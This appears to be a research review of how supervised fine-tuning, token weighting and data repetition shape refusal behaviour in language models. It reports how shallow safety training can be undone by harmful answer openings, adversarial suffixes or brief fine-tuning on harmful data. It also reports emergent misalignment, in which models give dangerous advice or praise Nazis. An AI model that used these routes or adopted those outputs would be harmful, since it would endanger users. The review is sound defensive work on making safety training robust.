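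Held-out loss can be misleading because it depends on exact wording. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the time, with 50% of its answers being refusals that start with "I" and 20% being refusals that start with "Sorry". If the held-out refusal starts with "Sorry", the model's loss on that word is 1.6. After many passes over refusals that start with "I", those shares might change to 97% and 2%. The model would then refuse 99% of the time, but its loss on "Sorry" would have risen to 3.9.

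### Early evidence from InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts, making 16 passes over the data. Held-out loss began to worsen after one pass, but more passes kept improving both human ratings and the score from a reward model, a program trained to predict those ratings. The team therefore chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward score instead of its held-out loss.

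The contractors who rated the answers were on the team that wrote the examples, so part of the improvement may reflect that team's tastes. Most requests were also ordinary ones, such as writing and brainstorming, so the ratings are weak evidence about refusals.

The reward model was more sensitive to repetition. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving up to 36 pairs, with each answer in as many as eight. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model over-fitted within a single pass. It stopped over-fitting when they processed all the pairs for a prompt in one update. Eight exposures therefore had a different effect when spread over separate updates than when combined in one. Copying an example differs from multiplying its loss mainly in this way, because copying spreads the exposures over separate updates.

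### Repeating long reasoning examples

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared repeating examples with adding new ones. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on 200 to 51,200 worked solutions with long written-out reasoning, making 1 to 256 passes over the data. Each update used one example, so 51,200 updates could mean one pass over 51,200 examples or 128 passes over 400.

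The table compares runs of 51,200 updates. Accuracy is the average over two mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. "Memorised" is the share of tokens in the training answers that the model ranked as most probable.

| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B: accuracy | Olmo3-7B: memorised | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
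| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% | 100% |

Repetition more than doubled Olmo's accuracy, even though its held-out loss rose substantially. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate for a single pass over the largest dataset, so the comparison did not favour repetition. Once Olmo had memorised the examples, more passes neither helped nor hurt. Qwen3-4B, the smaller Qwen model, memorised them sooner, and its score then fell to less than half of its best. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when memorisation is nearly complete, but even that would have been slightly late for Qwen3-4B.

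Most of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. On GPQA, the Olmo model finished 31% of its answers after one pass of training and 99% after 16 passes. The share of finished answers that were correct hardly changed, at 43% and 41%. The one-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case its reasoning also improved somewhat with more passes. Refusals are short and easy to finish, so repeating them in training is unlikely to bring a gain of this size.

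Another experiment suggests that the models learned the form of the answers more than their content. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo for 16 passes on 400 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and separately on 400 that ended in a right one. Training on the wrong solutions gave better results on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and on one of the competitions, and nearly the same results on the other. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more instructive. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model trained repeatedly on well-reasoned refusals has learned the reasons.

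Kopiczko and colleagues compared many passes over 200 examples with one pass over larger datasets, using the same number of updates. Both methods lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but repeating examples lowered them less.

### Repeating examples of business tasks

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found a larger loss of general abilities in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They work at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, and used 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models for one, two, four or eight passes. Some runs changed all the parameters, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

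Held-out loss reached its lowest point within about two passes through the training data in every case. By eight passes it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Another language model scored each model's task performance against criteria agreed with the customer, and these scores held steady or rose up to eight passes. A developer who relied on held-out loss would therefore have stopped at about two passes and missed any later improvement in the scores.

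O'Neill and colleagues also found a harm that the judge's scores did not show. They used IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. In the worst case, after full fine-tuning on customer support, it scored 0.73 at two passes and 0.34 at eight. About half of the combinations of model, method and task showed some decline with more passes, and LoRA did not prevent it. Training on one task also lowered scores on the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44.

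The judge's verdict is also weakened because O'Neill and colleagues had refined the training answers until they passed the same kind of evaluation, so a model that copied them closely would tend to score well. The decline on IFEval is more independent evidence, but repetition alone may not explain it. In one trial of eight passes, keeping the learning rate constant instead of gradually lowering it reduced the IFEval score from 0.39 to 0.15. Some of the damage attributed to repeated examples could therefore come from many large updates.

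These results seem to contradict Kopiczko and colleagues on the value of new data. In all 12 of O'Neill and colleagues' comparisons, training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower held-out loss than repeating 5,000 examples for the same number of updates, by 16% on average. But new data also gave a lower held-out loss in the reasoning experiment, even though repetition gave higher accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues did measure task performance in the runs with more data, but on only 50 examples each, too few to settle the question.

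Held-out loss can still help in choosing the learning rate and batch size. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only these two settings and kept the model, dataset and training method fixed, runs with lower loss generally received better scores from the judge. Loss was a poor guide for choosing the number of passes over the data or the model family. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks but received lower scores.

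### Time between repeats

The time between repeats may matter as much as the number of repeats. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on mathematics text, which they repeated in a fixed order. When they mixed in general web text as about 6% of the total, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes and then fell. When they added enough text to make each pass twice as long as the mathematics alone, so that repeats came further apart, accuracy peaked after about 175 passes. The 6% mixture barely changed the spacing but still did far better than mathematics alone, so variety helped as well.

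Zuo and colleagues estimate that their model forgot most of what was specific to a text after one to five billion further tokens. A fine-tuning set of 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each has only 200,000 tokens. If larger models forget at a similar rate, they would train on each refusal in such a set again long before forgetting it. Mixing in other examples would then help mainly by adding variety, as helpful answers did in the experiments on over-refusal, and only slightly by lengthening the gap between repeats.

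### Loss of variety after fine-tuning

Even a model that handles new requests well can become repetitive. *Mind the Gap* (2025) finds that instruction-tuned models produce significantly less varied output than their pretrained versions. In two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, for which every stage of training is public, DPO reduced variety much more than SFT did, and a final stage of reinforcement learning had little further effect. SFT may therefore not be the cause of a narrow range of refusals in a finished model.

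Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied SFT on its own and found that it also makes output less diverse. They tested nine models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including several with no earlier fine-tuning. They attribute the loss of diversity to the model neglecting rare patterns in the new examples and forgetting some of the range it had acquired in pretraining.

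They propose a loss that addresses both. It gives extra weight to tokens the model underestimates and sharpens the model's probabilities before comparing them with the data, so the unsharpened probabilities can stay more even. In their tests, this made output more varied without lowering its quality.

Such a loss could weaken refusals, however. Suppose 90% of the dataset's answers to a request are refusals, and the loss sharpens the model's probabilities with a temperature of 0.5, which squares them and rescales them to add up to one. A model with a 75% chance of refusing then fits the data perfectly, because the squares of 0.75 and 0.25 are in a ratio of nine to one. Sampled at a temperature of 1, it refuses 75% of the time, whereas a model trained with ordinary SFT would refuse 90% of the time. An operator could restore the 90% by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, but that would also remove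 the extra variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko raise the same concern, that a wider range of responses may include more unsafe ones.

### How DFT concentrates probability

DFT, which weights each token by the model's current probability for it, narrows output much more than ordinary SFT. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, prove where this leads in an idealised case. If each round of training fits its weighted target exactly, the probability of a token v after the next round is

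pₖ₊₁(v) ∝ p_data(v) × pₖ(v)

Here pₖ(v) is the model's probability for token v after k rounds, and p_data(v) is the token's share of the training data at that point in the text. Each round multiplies the probability by p_data(v), so the most common token in the data eventually gets all the probability.

This changes the effect of a developer's own weight. The table again uses 40 refusals and 60 compliant answers, but now all are responses to the same request, on the assumption that a single token determines whether the model refuses.

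| Training | Chance of refusing, weight 1 on refusals | Chance of refusing, weight 3 on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| DFT, 1 round | 3% | 10% |
| DFT, 5 rounds | 0.7% | 63% |
| DFT, 10 rounds | 0.1% | 98% |
| Ordinary SFT, end point | 40% | 67% |

Under ordinary SFT, no finite weight makes refusal certain. Under DFT, refusal eventually becomes certain if the weight gives refusals a majority, and disappears if the weight is any smaller. This change is slow at first because the model initially rarely refuses, so a short run mostly preserves its existing behavior.

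The rule applies to tokens rather than behaviours. DFT can therefore converge on compliance even when refusals have most of the weight, if the refusals begin with different words and the compliant responses all begin with the same one. For example, if refusals have 60% of the weight but are split evenly between three opening words, each opening has 20%, and DFT converges on the compliant opening, which has 40%.

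Hu and colleagues observed the narrowing in practice when they trained models for one pass on 10,000 mathematics problems. DFT quickly raised the probability of the top token and moved the model furthest from its starting point. The next table gives the average accuracy over eight answers to each test problem, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in those eight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B |
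|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% / 61.1% | 42.7% / 63.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 33.9% / 57.5% | 36.4% / 56.3% |
| DFT | 35.9% / 49.8% | 42.1% / 58.5% |
| DFT anchored to the original model | 36.5% / 56.0% | 43.8% / 58.7% |
| Fixed weights from the original model | 38.7% / 59.8% | 48.6% / 66.0% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT had higher average accuracy than SFT but solved fewer problems when given eight tries at each, which suggests that it kept repeating the same mistakes. For Qwen3-8B, DFT did better on both measures, so the loss of variety in its answers does not always outweigh the gain in accuracy.

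When a model should refuse, narrowing the range of its answers can be an advantage. A user who asks for fraud advice eight times is more likely to get it if the answers vary, and the developer wants all eight to be refusals. Narrowing is harmful if the model settles on complying, or if it learns one stock refusal that it also gives to an auditor with a legitimate question.

The method in the table's last row takes its weights from a frozen copy of the original model, so they don't change during training. This prevents the feedback that drives DFT towards certainty, but it works badly for rare behaviours. By the same reasoning as above, fixed weights would leave the chance of refusing at about 3% in the running example, however long training lasted. A developer would need an additional weight of about 28 on the refusals just to reach 50%.

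Hu and colleagues' own method gives the frozen copy a hint, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, so that useful tokens get higher weights. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the two measures to 42.7% and 64.7%. A note that a request is harmful might serve as a similar hint for refusals, but they tested the method only on mathematics and programming.

### Anchoring to the original model

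Anchored DFT, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, avoided DFT's losses on medical questions. Zhu and colleagues found that it also helped with programming. On four programming tests, Llama-2-7B averaged 20.3% before training, 19.8% after DFT, 26.4% after ordinary SFT and 27.0% after anchored DFT. In the table above, anchoring restored much of the variety that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had lost under DFT, but almost none of what Qwen3-8B had lost.

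Zhu and colleagues got consistent improvements with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model to the new one. This divergence is large when the new model gives little probability to text that was likely under the original, so penalising it keeps a broad range of answers available. The reverse divergence mainly penalises new text that was unlikely under the original, so it allows the new model to concentrate on a few familiar answers.

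For refusals, that range includes the compliant answers. Suppose that every example for a request is a refusal with weight w, and that a single token determines whether the model refuses. If p₀ is the original chance of refusing and λ is the strength of the anchor, ordinary SFT with this penalty ends at

p = (w + λp₀) / (w + λ)

Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.05 in their main experiments. At that strength, with p₀ at 5%, the chance of refusing levels off at about 95%. Anchored DFT levels off at almost the same point. Raising the weight to ten raises this limit to 99.5%. A developer could also apply the anchor only to harmless requests, where the original answers are worth keeping.

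Anchoring also increased memory use for Llama-2-7B from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by about 24%. A version with LoRA needed only 41 gigabytes, but its average on the medical questions was 39.45 instead of 42.03.

Other comparisons suggest that the best weighting depends on the task. In a 2026 study of token reweighting, Li and colleagues trained three models on mathematics and, separately, on programming. In mathematics, DFT beat SFT by about 15 to 17 points on every model. In programming, it beat SFT by 2.6 points on the smallest model but scored 1.0 and 5.7 points lower on the other two. After the mathematics training, Qwen3-4B also scored lower on tests of general ability with DFT than with SFT (45.6% against 48.2%).

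Li and colleagues also tested EAFT, which reduces a token's weight when the model gives high probability to a different one. Its mathematics scores were within about a point of ordinary SFT's and far below DFT's. Like DFT, EAFT would give little weight to the first word of a refusal if the model gave high probability to a word that begins a compliant answer.

### What carries over to aligned behaviour

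Most of these experiments concern mathematics, science questions or business tasks, so applying their results to refusals or honesty requires extrapolation. The gap between held-out loss and behaviour is the result most likely to apply, because it appeared with general instructions, long reasoning and customers' tasks. A developer who trains repeatedly on refusal examples should therefore decide when to stop by counting refusals on new harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble them, and should test instruction-following separately.

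The best number of passes is much less likely to carry over. In the larger models, long reasoning kept improving for 16 or more passes, partly because the models had to learn to finish. Refusing is far easier to learn. When Zbib and colleagues trained models only on refusals, some refused almost everything after 320 examples, before they had seen any example many times.

Upweighting also differs from these fine-tuning experiments, which repeated the whole dataset equally. A developer who triples 40 refusals and makes three passes shows the model each refusal nine times and every other answer three times. The model would probably memorise the refusals first. In small networks, the effect of example weights fades once the network fits every example, and the reasoning models came close to that point within 16 to 32 passes. If language models behave the same way, extra copies would matter most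 in the first few passes, and a developer who keeps training could lose that benefit while instruction-following continues to decline.

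## Tests of whether the trained behaviour holds up

The experiments on data and repetition mostly tested models on new requests under familiar conditions, so they reveal little about brittleness. Researchers test for brittleness by training the target behaviour and then changing how an answer begins, training the model further on something else, or wording questions to resemble part of the training data.

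### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Its first evidence came from pretrained models without safety training. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma-7B 85.4%, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining data contains enough refusals for a model to learn to finish one, so safety training could get most of its effect by changing only the opening words.

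Chat models appear to have learned something close to this. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To find where training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers from another model and computed, at each position k,

KL( p_chat(next token | request, tokens before k) ‖ p_base(next token | request, tokens before k) )

The chat models' predictions differed from those of their pretrained versions far more at the first few tokens of an answer than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, a chat model predicted the rest much as its pretrained version did.

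The model's behaviour matched the measurement. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. It almost never answered harmfully when it generated its own opening. This is brittleness rather than over-fitting, because the model handled unfamiliar requests well unless its answer began badly. The Behaviour Expectation Bounds framework describes a related theoretical weakness, in which a few bad sentences bring out a rare bad component of the model.

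Ordinary training data do little to prevent this. People who write example answers do not start explaining expense fraud and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening for training to penalise.

Some newer methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far safety training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with a baseline method and 9.0 with training in stages, making a typical unsafe token about 27 and 8,100 times less likely, respectively. Even the baseline therefore had some effect well past the opening.

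Shallow training also affects models that write out their reasoning. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that two safety-trained reasoning models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, had low or steadily falling divergence from their base model as the reasoning grew longer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before answering, and this model's divergence was spread across the assessment instead of concentrated in the first few tokens. However, a large divergence only means that training changed the model's predictions, so the answers still need to be tested.

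### Why training changes mainly the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove that shallow training can follow from the way language models continue text. They assume that, after some position in an answer, the pretrained model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, whether the answer is a refusal or a harmful one. SFT pushes on each token by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so tokens that are already almost certain contribute little to the gradient. The researchers show that the gradient at late positions is at most a constant times √ε, and that a fixed number of small updates leaves the late predictions close to those of the pretrained model. The same holds for DPO.

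Giving whole refusals extra weight does not change how strongly training pushes on one word relative to another. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05 and a later word has a probability of 0.99. The pushes on the two words are 0.95 and 0.01 with a weight of one, and 2.85 and 0.03 with a weight of three. The push on the first word is 95 times as large in both cases.

The assumption is stronger than the evidence for it. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to successive tokens of refusals and harmful answers. The averages rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. They take this to support a softer version of the assumption, since many wordings compete for probability in ordinary language. Still, a token with a probability of 0.5 receives half the maximum push, and a long refusal has many such tokens.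 The theorem probably explains part of the concentration, but a simpler explanation for why models fail to recover from harmful openings is that the training data lacks them.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to supply the missing cases. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the refusal directly followed the request; otherwise, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Training applied the loss only to the refusal. In the embezzlement case, a text of the second kind would contain the start of a list of fake expense reports, followed by a refusal.

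They also added harmless requests with the original model's own answers, so that training would not disturb its general behaviour, and weighted the two losses:

L = 0.2 × loss on refusals + 0.8 × loss on ordinary answers

The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers under each condition.

| Changed condition | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
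| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request with text optimised to cause compliance | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last two rows are the better evidence of robustness, because the training examples contained nothing like those conditions. The improvement came from a new kind of example, even though refusals had the smaller weight in the loss. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that test does not measure over-refusal.

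Lyu and colleagues tested whether models trained to recover from harmful openings also recover when harmful text appears in the middle of a refusal. With the shortest harmful passages tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 76.6% of the time after further training on ordinary refusals, and 18.4% after training on harmful openings. Training on examples with harmful text at many different points reduced the rate to 2.7%. The model trained this way did slightly worse on harmful openings than the one trained specifically on them, at 6.5% against 3.8%. Each kind of training worked best against the interruptions it had included, so recovery can fail when harmful text appears where the training did not place it.

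### Protecting refusals during later training

A few steps of later training can also remove refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the first few tokens changed most. Their second remedy is a loss that limits this change. It multiplies the usual push on each token by

w = 2σ( β log [ p_original(token) / p_current(token) ] )

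Each token's weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes that token more likely than it was in the original model. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.48 if it is the first token, 0.02 if it is one of the next four and 0.89 if it comes later. Training can therefore keep changing the body of an answer after it has almost stopped changing the opening.

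After training on the harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the protective loss and 88.9% with ordinary SFT. Harmless data did less damage, but training on conversation summaries still raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4% under ordinary SFT. The protective loss kept it at 3.2%, and the summaries scored only slightly lower, at 50.1 instead of 51.7. Here, weighting individual tokens makes behaviour less brittle. However, the loss only preserves refusals. It would slow training for a model that has to learn to refuse, because that model must change its opening words.

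In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) select tokens by identity rather than position. They compared a safety-trained model with its base model on harmful questions and found the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in Qwen2.5-7B cut harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect. But suppressing the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model did not need them for most of its safe answers.

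Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's relative probabilities for these tokens close to the original model's. Wang and colleagues compared PACT with the early-token loss, using 4,500 mathematics problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. Each cell gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, then mathematics accuracy.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Early-token loss | PACT |
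|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% / 56.6% | 94.5% / 81.7% | 80.0% / 56.0% | 29.5% / 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% / 73.4% | 87.0% / 75.6% | 78.5% / 77.6% | 0.0% / 75.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% / 73.5% | 86.0% / 75.7% | 42.5% / 78.6% | 14.5% / 79.8% |

The early-token loss worked much less well here than in the 2024 experiments, and on Qwen it also prevented any gain in mathematics. The models, the harmful data and the length of training all differed, so the table does not show which of these mattered.

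PACT's advantage comes mainly from how it weights tokens and which reference it uses, rather than from the number of tokens it penalises. In a test on news classification, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left the attack success rate at 73.0%, and restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered it only to 69.0%. Weighting those tokens by importance brought it to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference. The original model becomes less likely to refuse when given a harmful request together with the start of a harmful answer, so Wang and colleagues mixed in its predictions from the answer alone.

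### Elasticity as a theory of reversal

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason why later training undoes alignment, which is that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity. They distinguish resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its behaviour, from rebound, an aligned model's quick return to its pretrained behaviour when it is trained against its alignment.

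Their theorem treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since text that the model predicts well needs a shorter code. It considers a very large dataset D₁ for pretraining, a much smaller D₂ for alignment and a still smaller D₃ for later training. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to |D₁| / |D₂|. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs connected end to end:

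F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKL(model ‖ Dᵢ)

The size of a dataset corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in KL divergence to how far the spring stretches. The same force acts on the springs for the pretraining and alignment data, so the weaker one stretches more. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, later training moves the model about 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data, up to a constant factor.

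The proof assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, each in proportion to its size, which fits real fine-tuning poorly. Suppose that refusals make up 5% of the answers to a request in the pretraining data and all of the answers in the alignment data. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, joint training would give a refusal rate of about 5.1%. Real alignment training comes after pretraining and can make refusals almost certain. The theorem therefore starts from a barely aligned model and leaves out the order of training, although whether alignment is reversed depends on that order.

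Ji and colleagues also assume that the frequencies of answers in every dataset are independent and follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare. They name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of the theory. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because they measure fit as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression. In the theorem, this value rises for both datasets, yet they interpret the rise as a loss. The spring formula is best read as a hypothesis, and support for it has to come from the experiments.

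### Experiments on elasticity

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on general instructions, truthful answers and safe dialogues, and saved each model at three stages. They then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the later version was trained on the earlier version's outputs. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 against 0.202, but some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama2-13B on safe dialogues. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so it may have been lower because the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

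The rebound experiment is more relevant to upweighting. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe dialogues), then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the opposite training and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. Most of the decline came early, then scores levelled off.

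Ji and colleagues argue that more alignment training takes a model further from its pretrained behaviour, so it returns to that behaviour faster. A higher starting score leaves more room to fall, but it does not explain why these models ended lower. The spring formula does not explain this either, because it treats a larger alignment dataset as a stiffer spring, which should stretch less.

Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, rebound was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger in models with more pretraining. Rebound still appeared when the negative examples came first and the positive ones second, so it is not specific to good behaviour. The experiment added new examples instead of raising the weight on old ones, so it suggests but does not prove that heavy weights would make a behaviour easier to reverse.

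Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that depends on the variety of the examples. Using Ren's equation for how one training step changes other answers, they split the change in a model's aligned behaviour into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current predictions. In the simplest case, with a single token and no influence between different tokens, the rebound force is

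−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

Here p is the chance of refusing, aᵢ is the share of refusals that open with word i, and bᵢ is the same share for compliant answers. Suppose p is 0.9 and all compliant answers open with the same word. If all refusals also share one opening, the force is −0.8. If the refusals are spread evenly over five openings, the force is −0.08. On this account, heavily weighting a handful of identical refusals would make them easier to undo than varied refusals with the same total probability.

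The formula does not imply that greater certainty always makes refusals more fragile, because the total change also includes a factor of p(1 − p). With a single opening, the rebound contributes −0.072 at a 90% chance of refusing and −0.010 at 99%. In controlled experiments on safety training, however, less varied data led to stronger reversal. Huang and colleagues also found that models that had lost an aligned behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it, so earlier alignment training has a lasting effect even when the answers no longer show it.

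Particular examples in later training may also cause most of the damage to the trained behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 of 15,000 harmless instructions, chosen by how much each example would change the model's parameters.

| Examples chosen | Qwen2.5 7B: attack success rate | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success rate |
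|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Strongest push | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Medium push | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the strongest push also moved both models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But the gradients of these examples pointed only weakly towards the pretrained parameters, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41 in the last layer and none in the middle layers. Many of the examples were short-answer tasks, where a chat model's usual long answer differs greatly from the example. The damage could therefore come as much from a change of format as from a pull towards pretraining. The finding is a reason for developers not to give extra weight to the hardest examples when fine-tuning an aligned model on a new task.

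### Emergent misalignment and interleaved examples

Fine-tuning can also introduce bad behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in unrelated conversations. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a model can fit such data with a smaller change if it learns to behave badly in general than if it learns to do so only when writing code. Another is that training activates an internal representation of a bad character, which is part of the wider persona account of generalisation.

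A developer might counter bad examples by interleaving benign ones, which means spreading them through the fine-tuning data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 subtly bad answers in one of four subjects and added 5% benign examples, or about 270. A language model then judged the trained model's answers to 24 general questions. Each cell gives the share of misaligned answers, followed by the share of incoherent ones.

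| Bad training data | Nothing added | Random helpful answers | Selected helpful answers | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 19.0% | 0.6% / 14.6% | 0.3% / 13.1% | 0.7% / 12.1% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% / 22.7% | 2.3% / 20.0% | 0.8% / 15.0% | 1.3% / 16.1% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% / 11.2% | 4.4% / 13.3% | 1.5% / 10.6% | 4.9% / 12.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% / 19.4% | 1.4% / 26.1% | 1.3% / 14.9% | 0.6% / 17.0% |

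To select examples, Kaczér and colleagues compared the loss on each answer under deliberately misaligned models with the loss under the aligned one:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / aligned loss

An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model predicts the text especially poorly. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, but training on them made more answers to general questions incoherent, so the final method removed refusals. The most useful aligned examples were therefore ordinary helpful answers. The scores come from single runs, so small differences between the last three columns mean little.

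A KL penalty towards the original model also reduced misalignment, with very few incoherent answers. However, it kept the model from learning an artificial task that swapped the meanings of arithmetic signs. Accuracy on the altered versions was 0% to 1% with the penalty, compared with 30% to 38% for ordinary SFT. Interleaving did not interfere with that task.

Interleaving left the narrow bad behaviour in place. With the selected examples, the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 1.5% of general questions but to 52.4% of medical ones, about the same as without any defence. Kaczér and colleagues intended this, because they did not want a provider's safeguards to stop a model from learning what is in a customer's data. But a test with only general questions would make the model look almost safe.

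### Misalignment that depends on context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked whether benign examples remove broad misalignment or confine it to contexts that resemble the bad data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes in which only the fish dishes had poisonous ingredients. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions when 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. But at 20%, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests that mentioned boredom on a fishing trip and 4.3% of questions about making money quickly in the maritime industry. The answers did not have to involve food, so the bad behaviour was broad but depended on a narrow cue.

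Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. On ordinary questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. The rates were much higher when the prompt also asked for an answer in the form of code.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
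|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% multiplies the weight of good examples relative to bad ones by 36. For GPT-4o, this lowered misalignment in the code-like context by less than three percentage points. A model that can tell conversations from coding tasks can learn good behaviour in one and bad behaviour in the other. Extra weight on aligned conversations then improves behaviour that was already good.

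Training on good examples after the bad ones worked much better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. In the code-like context, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. This was still about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The result suggests that later alignment training does more than hide the problem, at least for this cue, although it did not remove it completely.

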